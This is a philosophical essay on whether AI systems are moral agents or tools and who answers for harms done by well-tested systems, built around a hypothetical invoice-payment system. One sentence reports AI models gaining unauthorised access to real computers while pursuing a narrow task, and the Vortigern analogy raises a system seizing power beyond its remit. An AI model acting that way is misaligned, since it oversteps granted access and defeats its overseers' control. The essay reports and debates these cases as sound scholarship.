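Suppose a guide dog leads its handler into the path of a bicycle, and a human guide does the same out of impatience. Both pursue goals, learn from experience and change their behaviour when its effects change. Trainers also teach guide dogs to refuse a command to step into traffic. The dog and the human both pass all four behavioural tests in the table. The handler may decide that the dog needs more training, but can demand an explanation and an apology only from the human. Moral agency in this sense must therefore require something that the tests do not measure.

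Floridi would call both of them moral agents, because *Information Ethics, its Nature and Scope* applies the term to any agent capable of actions that can cause good or evil. Search-and-rescue dogs qualify because they save lives, even though the search is only a game to them. Floridi considers the dogs accountable, which here means being the source of a good or bad action, but not responsible, which would require intentions, consciousness and other mental attitudes. More recently, he has described AI as a new kind of agency that involves no understanding or intention, according to *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's notice for one of his lectures.

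This usage usefully allows people to say that software caused a harm, and to correct or withdraw the software, without first deciding whether it has a mind. But it makes moral agency much easier to attain than most people would expect. Floridi imagines a human and an artificial agent in a hospital, one of which kills a patient while the other cures her. An observer with a video feed may be unable to tell which agent is human, and Floridi concludes that both are moral agents. Yet the observer would have to know which was human, and a good deal about what the killer understood, before deciding whether anyone deserved blame. Even if Floridi's label is correct, it leaves open most of what people want to know when they ask about moral agency.

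Fischer and Ravizza's condition comes closer to what is missing. Suppose a small supplier writes that it cannot pay its staff this week unless the firm immediately pays a bill that isn't due for another 20 days. A bookkeeper can see the staff's hardship as a reason to pay early, weigh it against the firm's need for cash, and defend the decision later. If the invoice system also pays early, the causal test might show that it did so because of the effect on the supplier. But the vendor may simply have trained it to prioritize any message that mentions wages.

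An assessor could test whether the system recognises reasons by changing the wording, inventing different kinds of hardship, or adding signs that the supplier is lying. It would be more plausible that the system does if it responded sensibly across many unfamiliar cases and could explain its choices in ways that matched its behaviour. That would still not satisfy Rehak, who also requires conscious decision. A low error rate would not show that the system recognises reasons, because a system can pay every bill correctly without recognising that anyone is owed anything.

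## Whether enough assurance makes a system a tool

Suppose the vendor has supplied all the evidence an owner could reasonably ask for. The specification fits the firm's needs, engineers have proved that the gate works, the system has made 30,000 correct payments in a row, and an audit found no sign that it behaves differently under test. The owner now gives the system about as much thought as the office calculator. It may seem that the system has become a tool, and that the question of whether it is an agent no longer arises.

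### The argument and its three readings

We can set out this thought as an argument:

1. A tool is something whose behaviour its user can foresee and direct to the user's own ends.
2. Enough assurance shows that this is true of an AI system.
3. So an AI system with enough assurance is a tool.

This is a reconstruction, not any particular author's position. Philosophers who call AI systems tools usually have other reasons, such as that people own the systems or that the systems have no intentions.

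The conclusion that the system is a tool could be about classification, use or responsibility. It could mean that the system belongs with calculators rather than bookkeepers. It could mean that the owner may use the system as people use a calculator, without checking each result. Or it could mean that only people and companies answer for a wrong payment, as they would if a calculator had caused it. All three claims are true of a good calculator, which makes them easy to confuse, but in other cases some can be true while others are false.

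| Case | Is it an agent? | Can people rely on it without checking? | Who answers for its mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good calculator | No | Yes | Its user or maker |
| Drill that often slips | No | No | Its user or maker |
| Well-trained guide dog | Yes, by behavioural definitions | Mostly | Its handler or trainer |
| Excellent bookkeeper | Yes | Mostly | The bookkeeper, and perhaps the firm |

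The owner might therefore be right to stop checking the invoice system and to hold only people responsible for its mistakes, but wrong to conclude that it is not an agent.

### Predictable agents and unreliable tools

Suppose a bookkeeper has worked for the firm for 20 years and has made two mistakes in 100,000 payments. The owner can foresee what the bookkeeper will do with almost any invoice, and can direct the work by explaining what the firm needs. The bookkeeper therefore meets the definition in the first premise but is obviously an agent. The owner can predict the payments largely because the bookkeeper is an agent who cares about paying what the firm owes.

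A defender of the argument could add that a tool has no ends of its own. The bookkeeper wants a salary, and so is not a tool. This is a better definition, but it makes the second premise much harder to support, because a low error rate shows how well a system serves its owner's ends and is little evidence of whether it has its own.

A tool can also be unpredictable. A drill that slips in every third hole is still a tool, even though its user cannot foresee where it will go. If the invoice system unexpectedly pays a forged bill that it should have held, that does not show that the system is an agent, because it may just be a bad tool.

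The first premise has a more disturbing consequence. Aristotle's *Politics* describes a ship's rudder as a lifeless instrument and the look-out man as a living one, and his *Nicomachean Ethics* describes a slave as "a living tool" and a tool as "a lifeless slave". Masters could often foresee what enslaved people would do and could direct it by force, but those people were still agents, and "tool" described the position that others had forced on them. Even Aristotle, who defended slavery, did not think "tool" described them completely. He held that a master could not be friends with a slave as a slave but could be friends with him as a man, since there is some justice between any people who can share in a system of law or make an agreement.

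Assurance can even strengthen the case for calling a system an agent. Dennis and colleagues, for example, prove that a program never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. Their proof is about how the program selects actions, so it gives someone who doubted that the program selects actions to reach goals less reason to doubt it.

Verification can also support treating a system as a tool. The small program that decides on payments from five yes-or-no beliefs has only 32 cases, and engineers who have checked them all may reasonably regard it as a device that follows a short rule. They would probably judge a planner differently if it finds its own way to a goal in millions of situations. The classification depends on what engineers discover about the system, not on how confident they are in the discovery.

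### When the evidence changes

The second premise is that assurance shows a system's behaviour to be foreseeable. For most AI systems, this is true only statistically. An owner with good evidence about the error rate can forecast how many payments will be wrong in a year, but not which ones. Such a forecast may be enough to justify using the system.

Assurance is not enough to settle what kind of thing a system is. Suppose the evidence covers printed invoices but not handwritten ones. If assurance settled the question, the system would stop being a tool when it went from reading a printed invoice to reading a handwritten one, even though the software had not changed.

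How much assurance is enough also depends on the stakes. An error rate that justifies approving a $1,000 invoice unread does not justify approving a $1 million transfer unread. If enough assurance made a system a tool, the same system would be a tool for small payments but not for large ones, yet people don't classify calculators by the size of the sums they do on them.

A firm may also lose assurance that it thought it had. Suppose the vendor discovers that engineers had tuned the system on the invoices used to test it, which invalidates the test results. The software has not changed. If being a tool depends on how the system behaves, the discovery does not change whether it is a tool. In that case, assurance can be evidence that a system is a tool but cannot make it one.

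If being a tool depends instead on what people have been shown, the system stopped being a tool on Friday. It might also have been a tool for the vendor, who had seen the test results, but not for an owner who hadn't. We don't usually classify things this way. A laboratory report that a mushroom is safe gives us good reason to eat it, and the report's withdrawal gives us good reason to leave it alone, but neither changes whether the mushroom is poisonous.

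### A tool as a role

The best reply is that "tool" names a role, not a kind of thing. In *Computer systems* (2006), Deborah Johnson gives the example of a tribesman who picks up a stick and throws it at an animal as a spear. The stick has become a tool although nothing in it has changed. On this view, a system can gain or lose the role as the evidence changes. A lift whose safety certificate has lapsed is the same lift, but the building's manager should stop people from riding in it.

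A system can also be treated as a tool only within its operating conditions, meaning the inputs, tasks and surroundings for which evidence supports a claim about it. The owner might use the invoice system as a tool for printed invoices of up to $5,000 from suppliers whose bank details have not changed, and supervise it for everything else. Phone calls to check the 250 or so payments that follow a change of bank details would take about 42 hours a year.

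This is a sensible way to run a payment system, but it saves the argument only by making it a claim about how the system is used. We cannot tell from something's role what else it is. Aristotle's look-out man had the role of an instrument and was also an agent, so "tool" and "agent" are no longer alternatives. The role does not settle responsibility either. A look-out who falls asleep may be to blame for the shipwreck, and a bookkeeper whose work nobody checks still owes the owner an explanation for a mistake.

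A system may also need more than dependability to be a tool. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) take from Martin Heidegger the idea that a tool has a definite purpose and gets its meaning from people applying it to a problem. They think this idea fits modern AI poorly because AI systems are increasingly general and can act through other digital services without a person in between. A system that only processes invoices fits the idea better than an assistant that also negotiates contracts and books travel, even if the evidence that each is dependable is equally good.

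### Neither an instrument nor an expert

The claim about use compares relying on an AI system with relying on a calculator. In *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, Duede (2022) argues that the two need different justifications, at least when the AI uses deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Scientists most often depend on instruments and experts, and Duede finds that deep learning fits neither category.

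Some instruments work by exploiting a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation passing through an electrified gas frees an electron, which frees more electrons, until the charge is large enough to detect. People can rely on such a process before they understand it. Galileo kept improving his telescopes although nobody could yet explain refraction properly, and alchemists used litmus to test for acids centuries before modern chemistry. Once tests have shown the conditions in which such an instrument works, people can rely on it in those conditions because the physical process is regular. Mercury, for example, always expands at the same rate when heated.

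Other instruments carry out a procedure based on theory. A computer simulation, for example, may find approximate solutions to equations that nobody can solve exactly. Scientists can't check every step of a long simulation, but they know which mathematical principles it applies and when those principles hold. They could in theory do the calculation by hand.

A trained neural network is a mathematical function, so no physical law connects an invoice to the network's answer in the way that one connects heat to the expansion of mercury. The network carries out a procedure, but nobody can state the general rules it has learned or the conditions in which they hold. Duede thinks that test scores alone cannot make up for this, because models that do equally well in tests can behave very differently in use. Two versions of the invoice system might have the same test score, but only one might read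 the dates correctly when a supplier starts writing the day before the month. A thermometer that is accurate at 20 and 30 degrees is very unlikely to fail at 25, but the network's success on test invoices gives no comparable reason for confidence about other invoices.

Duede's example of trusting an expert is a physicist who believes a mathematician's claim that a theorem is true. The physicist cannot follow the proof but knows that the mathematician is well regarded and that other mathematicians have reviewed it. These are good reasons only because someone has examined the proof. Even if a neural network has reasons for its answers, nobody can examine them in that way. Researchers can estimate how an answer would change if the input were slightly different and infer what the network was responding to. But scientists do not assess a colleague's argument by estimating what the colleague would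 have said to a different question.

Duede concludes that reliance on deep learning can be justified in a new way, with researchers studying the model itself through observation and experiment, as they would study something in nature. Duede also accepts that opacity does not matter where people can verify the output independently. An AI-written proof that a trusted checker accepts is an example.

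The contrast with experts seems too sharp. An experienced fraud investigator may recognise a forgery without being able to explain how, and colleagues may reasonably rely on the investigator's record. The contrast with instruments has held up better. Researchers have learned much about the internals of neural networks since 2022, but they still cannot state all the rules a large network follows or say where those rules will fail.

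An AI system could still be a tool, because Duede's subject is what justifies belief in a system's reliability. Telescopes and simulations are both tools, even though people have different reasons for relying on them. But if Duede is right, owners who rely on an AI system as casually as on a calculator may be overlooking the need for a different kind of evidence.

Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025), in *Foundation models for research*, ask whether the large models that scientists now use are research tools or research partners. They think comparing a model to a thermometer is too narrow, because a model reflects its developers' many decisions about data and training, and the work of scientists who had to trust one another to produce the data. They still recommend that scientists merely rely on models and reserve trust for people and organisations, because this keeps it clear who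 is responsible. This reason for classing models as tools does not depend on how well the models have been tested.

### Views that do not depend on reliability

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, also bases the classification on responsibility. The title means that robots should be servants people own, not that owning a person would be acceptable. Bryson has since said in an interview for Imaginary Worlds' *The Robot Uprising* that she regrets the title, because people cannot separate the word "slave" from the history of owning humans.

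Bryson calls a robot "an agent, an actor", and counts digital assistants as robots because they too perceive and change the world. But people design robots, own them and set their goals, either directly or by deciding how the robots acquire their intelligence. Bryson therefore argues that responsibility should work as it does for any other tool. The operator is normally at fault for any damage, unless the system malfunctioned because the company built it badly.

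On this view, a badly tested robot is just as much a tool as a well tested one. Calling the badly tested robot a tool may even matter more, since its maker has more mistakes to blame on it. Bryson gives the example of an unstaffed railway station that usually works well. But when a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. Bryson worries that companies will come to owe their customers only what a machine can do, instead of what a person could reasonably have done.

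In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson argues that people must decide, rather than discover, whether AI should count as a moral agent, because societies construct both their machines and their ethical systems. If so, no amount of assurance could settle the moral question, though assurance would still be relevant to whether anyone should use the system.

Bryson's account of responsibility is persuasive, but ownership cannot show what something is, since people have been owned as slaves. It has also become harder to say that people determine a system's goals. The Claude models that gained unauthorised access to real computers were pursuing a narrow task in a way their developer did not want. Bryson could reply that developers answer for how a system acquires its goals, including unintended ones. That would preserve the claim about responsibility, but it would not show that the system is a tool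 in every other respect.

Johnson reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of action. Suppose John and Jack have the same beliefs and desires about Mary, but only John shoots her. Johnson thinks the difference is that John intended to act, and that this intention came from his freedom. A computer's internal states can cause it to harm people, but it has no such intention, so it can be part of someone's action but cannot be a moral agent on its own.

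One of Johnson's examples is a landmine that kills a child many years after a battle. The mine explodes without anyone's help, but its designer and the soldiers who laid it are part of the explanation of the death. Johnson applies the same reasoning to a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers, infects them with a worm and learns better methods as it goes. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly what it does, but Johnson writes that this "makes no difference" and means only that they have taken a risk.

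This contradicts the first premise, since Johnson gives the same account of software whether or not people can foresee its behavior. But Johnson would not call software a mere tool in either case, and describes computers as "moral entities" because their designers have built purposes into them that affect what people do. The vendor that makes its system pay certain suppliers early has built in such a purpose.

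Johnson concludes that computers can never be independent moral agents, but also accepts that nobody can know whether a computer's unpredictability resembles human freedom in the way that matters for morality. That admission supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody has shown that computers are independent moral agents.

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, argues that an agent must act with forethought and intention, and regulate and reflect on its own conduct, which machines cannot currently do. This claim is more open to new evidence than Bryson's or Johnson's. A coding agent that plans a day's work, notices a mistake and changes its plan seems to have at least some forethought and self-regulation. Margaryan could answer that these are only imitations, but would then need to explain how evidence could be used to distinguish the two. Margaryan also says that AI should remain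 firmly under human control. That may be good advice even if AI is not a tool, and it would be more urgent if AI were an agent.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari takes the opposite view. In a talk at Davos in January 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he said that AI is "not just another tool" but an agent, because it can learn, change and make decisions by itself. He compared it to a knife that can decide for itself whether to cut salad or commit murder. On this view, assurance based on a long record of good decisions might give people good reason to keep using an AI system, but it would not make the system a tool, because the system would still be making its own decisions.

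Harari also tells of Vortigern, a king in fifth-century Britain who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. They fought as agreed and then took over the country. Their record in battle was poor evidence that they would go home afterwards. Likewise, a system's record within its operating conditions may be poor evidence of what it would do with more power.

Whether a system counts as an agent depends largely on what it means to decide. A thermostat decides whether to turn on the heating, but only in a thin sense that raises no fear of it taking over. Harari also mentions learning, which narrows his claim but does not establish the kind of reflection that Margaryan requires. Harari and Margaryan could therefore agree about what a system does while disagreeing about whether to call it an agent. Harari and Bryson are closer still, since both accept that AI acts in the world.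 Bryson argues that this should not let its owners escape responsibility.

### Between tool and agent

Schmitz and Bryson write that AI is "neither exactly a simple tool nor itself a moral agent", which qualifies Bryson's earlier position. They compare AI in a government office with the office's rules, records and chains of command. They call these the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of an organisation, which help people to act but do not decide what the organisation should do. An official may cite a rule or an AI system's output to explain a decision, but remains answerable for the decision.

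Assurance matters to this account because verification helps to make human responsibility possible. Schmitz and Bryson argue that it is illegitimate to credit or blame people for outputs they cannot verify as right or wrong, at least within some margin. If an AI system marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can check the result by reading both documents, even if nobody can explain the model. This connects assurance with responsibility more plausibly than the original argument does, because poor evidence leaves people unable to answer for a system's results but does not make the system an agent.

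Schmitz and Bryson think such checks will always be feasible in government, as long as people can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out. But people who can check any one decision may not have time to check them all. The owner of the invoice system, for example, has no time to read every invoice, and so would have to depend on samples and on the vendor's evidence.

Two other proposals emphasise how things shape human action without being agents. Brey (2014) would call such things "moral factors", a term for any part of a social or material arrangement with moral implications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes Peter-Paul Verbeek's similar idea that technologies are "active mediators". A search engine, for example, influences what people see by how it orders results. The invoice system's risk scores likewise influence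 which suppliers the owner telephones, whether or not the scores are accurate, so better assurance would not make the system neutral.

In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) propose three categories of system, based on how deeply a system is involved in computing, the physical world, social life and thinking. "Confined actors", such as industrial robot arms, have little social involvement. "Socially-aware interactors" include companion robots and AI tutors. "Integrated agents" would be deeply involved in all four areas and pursue long-term goals, as future systems that run cities might. Each category would have its own rules, up to a limited form of legal personhood for integrated agents.

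A system can change category without any change to its design. For example, a robot bought for cleaning may become an elderly person's main companion. Ning and Ding therefore want regulators to reassess systems after major updates, after a period such as 12 months, or when people report that their relationships with a system have changed. It can make sense, then, to reclassify a system over time, but the reason here is a change in how people live with it, not in how much evidence they have that it works, so a dependable companion robot and an undependable one could belong to the same category.

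The proposal could also conflict with assurance. Ning and Ding would give the middle category some "protection against arbitrary deactivation", because people can suffer when they lose a machine they are attached to. But an owner who discovers that the evidence for a system was faulty may need to switch it off at once. Such a shutdown presumably would not be arbitrary, though a regulator would have to say so clearly.

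In *Fictionalism about Agentic AI* (2025), the philosopher Anthony Fisher suggests treating AI agents as fictional characters. Children can pretend the living-room floor is lava without believing it. Similarly, people could say that an AI agent made a decision and is accountable for it "according to the fiction", while accepting that it is not really a moral agent. As the storytellers, developers would have to make the fiction clear to users. The fiction could specify when the AI agent is responsible and when the developer or the user is. Fisher thinks this would help to fill responsibility gaps, cases in which nobody seems to be responsible for a harm.

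People often talk about software as if it were a person, and the fiction can be convenient. If the invoice system signs its emails "Anna from accounts", employees can say that Anna checks the bank details without committing themselves to any theory of agency. But employees who believe this will stop checking the details themselves, whether or not the software does, so assurance must show when it is safe to rely on that belief. The fiction is less useful after a loss. If the system sends $4,800 to a fraudster, Anna cannot repay it, so the owner and the vendor still have to settle which of them should bear the cost.

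## Moral responsibility for what assured systems do

Philosophers commonly hold that people deserve blame for a harm only if they had enough control over what happened and knew enough about it. A bookkeeper who knowingly pays a friend's fake invoice meets both conditions. A bookkeeper who pays one at gunpoint lacks control, and one who falls for a perfect forgery lacks knowledge. Ignorance excuses people only if they could not reasonably have known better, so it does not excuse a bookkeeper who never opens the invoices.

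When an AI system causes harm, every person involved may fail one of these conditions, and the system may not be the sort of thing that can deserve blame. If someone still ought to answer for the harm, there is a responsibility gap.

### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from ordinary machines. The manufacturer transfers control to the operator by supplying a manual that explains what the machine will do. Common knowledge can take the place of a written manual. Everyone knows how candles work, so someone who burns down a house with one is responsible for the fire. But if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user expects that.

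Learning machines upset this division. In one of Matthias's examples, the lifts in an office tower learn from traffic where to wait. One day they strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The operator could not have predicted this, and the manufacturer can reply that the lifts had changed their own settings since leaving the factory. Because such machines learn by trial and error, some mistakes are part of how they work and not defects. Matthias accepts that some accidents have always been nobody's fault, as when a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. But learning machines would make such cases common, and Matthias doubts that people will give the machines up.

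*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to weapons. Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly signalled that they want to surrender. Its designers built it to make choices they could not predict, and the commander who sent it could not control those choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks a just war requires someone to be responsible for such deaths, so he concludes that using these weapons is wrong.

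Simpson and Müller (2015) reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* that people who equip someone for a dangerous task cannot excuse themselves by pointing to that person's partial independence. The adults who arm child soldiers are responsible for the killings that follow, even if the children are nearly mature enough to answer for themselves. Similarly, it is negligent to hand a learner the keys to a car and stay at home. This reply is convincing when the people in charge know that harm is likely, but less so when they have excellent evidence that it is unlikely, which is the situation assurance creates.

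### What assurance changes

An assurance case can help users foresee how a learning system will fail, as a manual does for an ordinary machine. Once the owner of the invoice system has seen good evidence, they know that about five payments a year will go wrong and that most of the errors will follow a change of bank details. An owner who then ignores these changes cannot claim that nobody could have foreseen the loss. Assurance therefore strengthens users' responsibility by letting them foresee more.

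Matthias rejects this reply in a footnote. He argues that even if 97 per cent of lifts work within 1 per cent of their best performance, errors can still happen, so we cannot use the figure to decide who is responsible for one. He is right about the individual error, since the owner could not have known which payment would fail. But the owner decided to run a system with a certain error rate, and that rate is the relevant knowledge for that decision. A surgeon who offers an operation that kills one patient in 100 does not know which patient will die, but must still be able to justify offering it.

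The same evidence also gives the owner an excuse, since it is not careless to rely on a system when there are good grounds for doing so. So assurance makes people more responsible for deciding to rely on a system, but less blameworthy if it fails.

### The ruined supplier

Suppose the invoice system performs exactly as expected, making 10,000 payments in its first 50 working days and getting one wrong. The firm owes a small printing business $4,800, but the system sends the money to another company with a nearly identical name. The printer assumes the firm is paying late, as customers often do. By the time anyone discovers the mistake, the printer has missed a loan repayment and gone out of business.

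Four people might be to blame, though in a small firm the first and last are usually the same person.

| Person | What they controlled | What would make them blameworthy |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Whether to check payments, and how to handle complaints | Telling the printer that the records show the invoice as paid, without looking further |
| The developer | The design and its documentation | Knowing that similar names cause errors, and not saying so |
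| The assessor | What the certificate said | Vouching for an error rate that the evidence did not support |
| Whoever set the tolerated error rate | How much risk other people would bear | Counting only the firm's losses |

If nobody did any of the things in the last column, the case for blame is weak. The assessor is perhaps the easiest to accuse unfairly, because one payment did go wrong, but the assessor had said that about one in 10,000 would. But an assessor who vouches for the system without evidence does something wrong even if no payment ever fails.

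The person who set the tolerated error rate needs more attention, because that decision made it almost certain that somebody would suffer an error. Simpson and Müller call the degree of reliability a system ought to have its tolerance level. It depends on how valuable the system is, what it would cost to make it more reliable, how much harm its failures would do, and who would suffer it. For a bridge, the tolerance level might be set by the heaviest vehicle and the strongest earthquake it must withstand. If the bridge collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and if it collapses because a driver took a seven-ton truck over a bridge meant for five tons, the driver is. But if it collapses in a flood expected only once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is to blame, because the money for a stronger bridge would have done more good elsewhere.

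For some products, a single failure does not show whether they are reliable enough, because that depends on how often they fail. Simpson and Müller's example is Mefloquine, a malaria drug that can cause hallucinations. Suppose it ought to cause them in no more than one patient in 1,000. If it meets that standard, the manufacturer is not to blame when a patient hallucinates, but it is still responsible for the hallucinations and may owe the patient compensation. Simpson and Müller therefore reject Sparrow's claim that there is a gap in responsibility for weapons, but they accept a narrower gap, in which no one is to blame for failures that a justified tolerance level allows.

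The printer's case seems to fall into this narrower gap, but only if the firm's tolerance level was justified. The firm chose it by looking at its own losses of about $5,000 a year. By the earlier rule for when checking pays, reading a $4,800 invoice costs 50 cents and prevents an expected loss of

0.9 × 1/10,000 × $4,800 ≈ $0.43

so the owner leaves it unread. Now suppose that a missed payment of this size has a one-in-ten chance of destroying a business worth $100,000. The loss to consider becomes $14,800, a reading prevents an expected loss of $1.33, and the owner should have read the invoice. If the chance of ruin were only one in 1,000, the figure would be 44 cents, and leaving the invoice unread would still be reasonable. Whether the owner is to blame therefore depends partly on whether they could have known how fragile their suppliers were.

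Even if the total is correct, the owner must also be able to justify the risk to the printer. Simpson and Müller discuss a case from the philosopher James Lenman, in which 20 million people each face a one-in-500,000 risk of death. One policy halves everyone's risk, leaving 20 expected deaths. Another leaves only 11 but raises the risk fivefold for one million of them. The second policy seems unfair to those million people, even though it saves more lives. An invoice system could be unfair in the same way if it rarely misread large suppliers' printed invoices but often misread small suppliers' handwritten ones.

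Simpson and Müller set two conditions for weapons. Civilians must face less risk than from an all-human force, and that risk must be as low as technologically feasible. If the firm's last bookkeeper misdirected one payment in 5,000, the invoice system halves the printer's risk and meets the first condition. It may still fail the second, for instance if it could have emailed each supplier to confirm payment, which would probably have alerted the printer in time.

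### Denials of the gap

Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap even when nobody has been careless. In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. In a normal cycle, the factory builds the intended car, and the person is responsible for the result. In another cycle, a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to do without it. It may be too much to hold the person entirely responsible for the new design, but Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything. They followed a program that allowed for such adaptation, and they could not have refused to start, whereas an animal can often choose whether to respond.

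The argument gives a reason not to blame the robots, but it does not show that anyone else deserves blame. The owner of the invoice system may have started it two years ago, but we can infer little from that alone about what they could foresee or control when it paid the wrong company.

The philosopher Jan-Hendrik Heinrichs thinks the word "responsibility" is the problem. It suggests a judge questioning a defendant, and it combines several relations, such as having to give reasons, deserving blame and having to compensate, each of which can hold without the others. In the printer's case, the owner should explain what happened and the vendor should fix the software, while perhaps nobody deserves blame. Heinrichs also points out that a log of what caused an output is not a justification. The log might record that the system matched the wrong name, but only people can say why they thought the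 system was good enough to use. Separating these relations helps but doesn't fully remove the gap, because someone who thinks the printer's ruin calls for blame will still find nobody to blame.

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that there is too much responsibility, not too little. Kiener is concerned with answerability, which means that others can reasonably ask a person to account for what they did. On this view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. In Bernard Williams's example, a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be appalling to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care.

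Many people contribute to what an AI system does. Kiener lists engineers, testers, regulators, users, interface designers and safety consultants, all of whom have some duty to guard against accidents. An assessor would be answerable too if the owner stopped checking because of the assessor's report. In practice, nobody can question all these people, but singling out a few would be arbitrary.

Kiener is persuasive about the printer. "We expected one error in 10,000" may be a good defence against blame, but it is a poor thing to say to someone who has lost a business, at least without an apology and an explanation. The choice of whom to ask first seems less arbitrary than Kiener suggests, because the printer dealt with the owner and has probably never heard of the assessor. Kiener also suggests that if people answered for harms properly, further blame would be needed only if their answers revealed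 a fault. Gogoshin (2024) goes further in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*. Gogoshin accepts that AI creates responsibility gaps but denies that they are new or threaten anything worth protecting, since societies can pursue justice and discourage harm without treating blame as something people deserve. Readers who think some wrongdoers deserve blame will not find this reassuring, but it is easier to accept in a case like the printer's, where nobody meant any harm.

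Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could also volunteer to accept "blank check" responsibility for what autonomous weapons do. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes a more careful version based on advance medical directives, in which patients state what treatment they want if they later cannot decide. Commanders would first study a weapon in simulation, slowed down or sped up to a pace people can follow, and then authorise in advance what it may do. Assurance is important here because someone who accepts responsibility for an untested system takes the blame without much knowledge of it or control over it.

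### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the political debate about autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives two conditions for it. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that people can trace the system's actions to at least one person involved in its design or use who properly understands both what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for it.

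Neither condition requires a person to approve every action. An owner could have meaningful control without ever reading an ordinary invoice, and might lack it despite clicking "approve" 200 times a day. The system fails to track the owner's reasons if the vendor has designed it to pay certain suppliers early in return for fees. It may fail the tracing condition if the vendor understands only the software and the owner understands only the suppliers.

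Assurance can help with both conditions. Tests and audits provide evidence that a system responds to the right reasons, and a clear assurance case can give the owner the understanding that tracing requires. Meaningful control does not prevent every error, though. A system that pays the right company 9,999 times in 10,000 tracks the owner's reasons very well, but its one error still ruined the printer. Meaningful control ensures that someone can answer for the decision to use the system, but there may be no one to blame for a particular failure.

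Putting a person in charge without giving them real control can make matters worse. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame when a system they could barely control fails. The crumple zone in a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame and the technology is protected. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, warn that designers often keep people involved to handle unexpected events, even though those people may be unable to do so.

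Suppose the firm asks a clerk to approve every payment but gives the clerk five seconds for each and only the system's own summary to look at. When a payment meant for the printer goes elsewhere, the log shows that the clerk approved it. Yet the summary showed a familiar name, and the clerk had already seen thousands of correct payments. Good assurance can make this problem worse, because the rarer errors become, the harder it is to stay alert for them.

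### Measuring the operator's share

Douer and Meyer's ResQu model measures how much a person contributes to what a system does. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty in which a fair coin toss counts as one bit. Let *Y* be the automation's recommendation and *Z* the action that follows. The person's causal share is

H(*Z* | *Y*) / H(*Z*)

The person's share is the uncertainty about their action that remains once the recommendation is known, divided by the uncertainty before it is known. The share is zero if they always follow the recommendation, because no uncertainty remains, and 100 per cent if their action is unrelated to it.

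Suppose the invoice system refers odd invoices to a clerk with a recommendation to pay or hold. Half of these invoices are forgeries, and paying a forgery is as bad as holding a genuine invoice. The clerk would be right 77 per cent of the time without help. Douer and Meyer's example assumes that the person and the automation use unrelated evidence, and that the person gives the recommendation exactly the weight it deserves. Their method gives these results for three versions of the system.

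| System right alone | Clerk overrules it | Right together | Clerk's causal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 15% | 84% | 62% |
| 93% | 1.6% | 94% | 12% |
| 98.8% | 0.03% | 98.8% | 0.4% |

In the second row, the clerk pays half of the invoices, so the uncertainty about the action is one bit. Once we know the recommendation, the chance that the clerk will depart from it is only 1.6 per cent, which leaves 0.12 bits, or 12 per cent of the original uncertainty.

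The clerk's share falls because a sensible person defers more to a better adviser. The clerk has the same skill and the final say in both the first and last rows, but in the last row almost never has a good enough reason to disagree. Douer and Meyer also find that it can make no difference whether the clerk must approve each action or may only stop it, since the same information may lead to the same decisions. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading. The person's share is higher if their priorities differ greatly from the designers'. In one example, in which the automation is much more capable than the person, this raises the share from under 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent.

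A person's moral responsibility doesn't necessarily decrease as their causal share does. A clerk who ignores the system and tosses a coin has a share of 100 per cent, and one who approves every recommendation without looking has a share of zero, but both are neglecting their job. Causal share is also an average over many decisions, so a clerk with an average share of 0.4 per cent could still be to blame for one payment if a colleague had just warned them that the letter was a forgery.

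If the share is low because the clerk could not have done better, it seems right to blame the clerk less. Douer and Meyer distinguish causal responsibility from role responsibility, the duties that come with someone's job, and worry about jobs whose duties exceed the person's actual influence. The clerk with five seconds per payment has such a job. But the calculation leaves out the people who chose the system, set its limits and gave the clerk so little time. As the system improves, outcomes depend more on their decisions and less on the clerk's, so they should often get more of the blame and the clerk less.

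### Which answers depend on the system being a tool

Calderonio's argument depends on denying that AI is an agent. If the robots had really decided to redesign the car, it would be harder to attribute the new design to the person who pressed the button. Heinrichs's criticism is similarly limited to systems that support human action. Heinrichs expects that a system with a human ability to generalise would probably count as the author of its own actions. Sparrow's argument requires a machine between these two kinds, independent enough to excuse its commander but not developed enough to deserve punishment.

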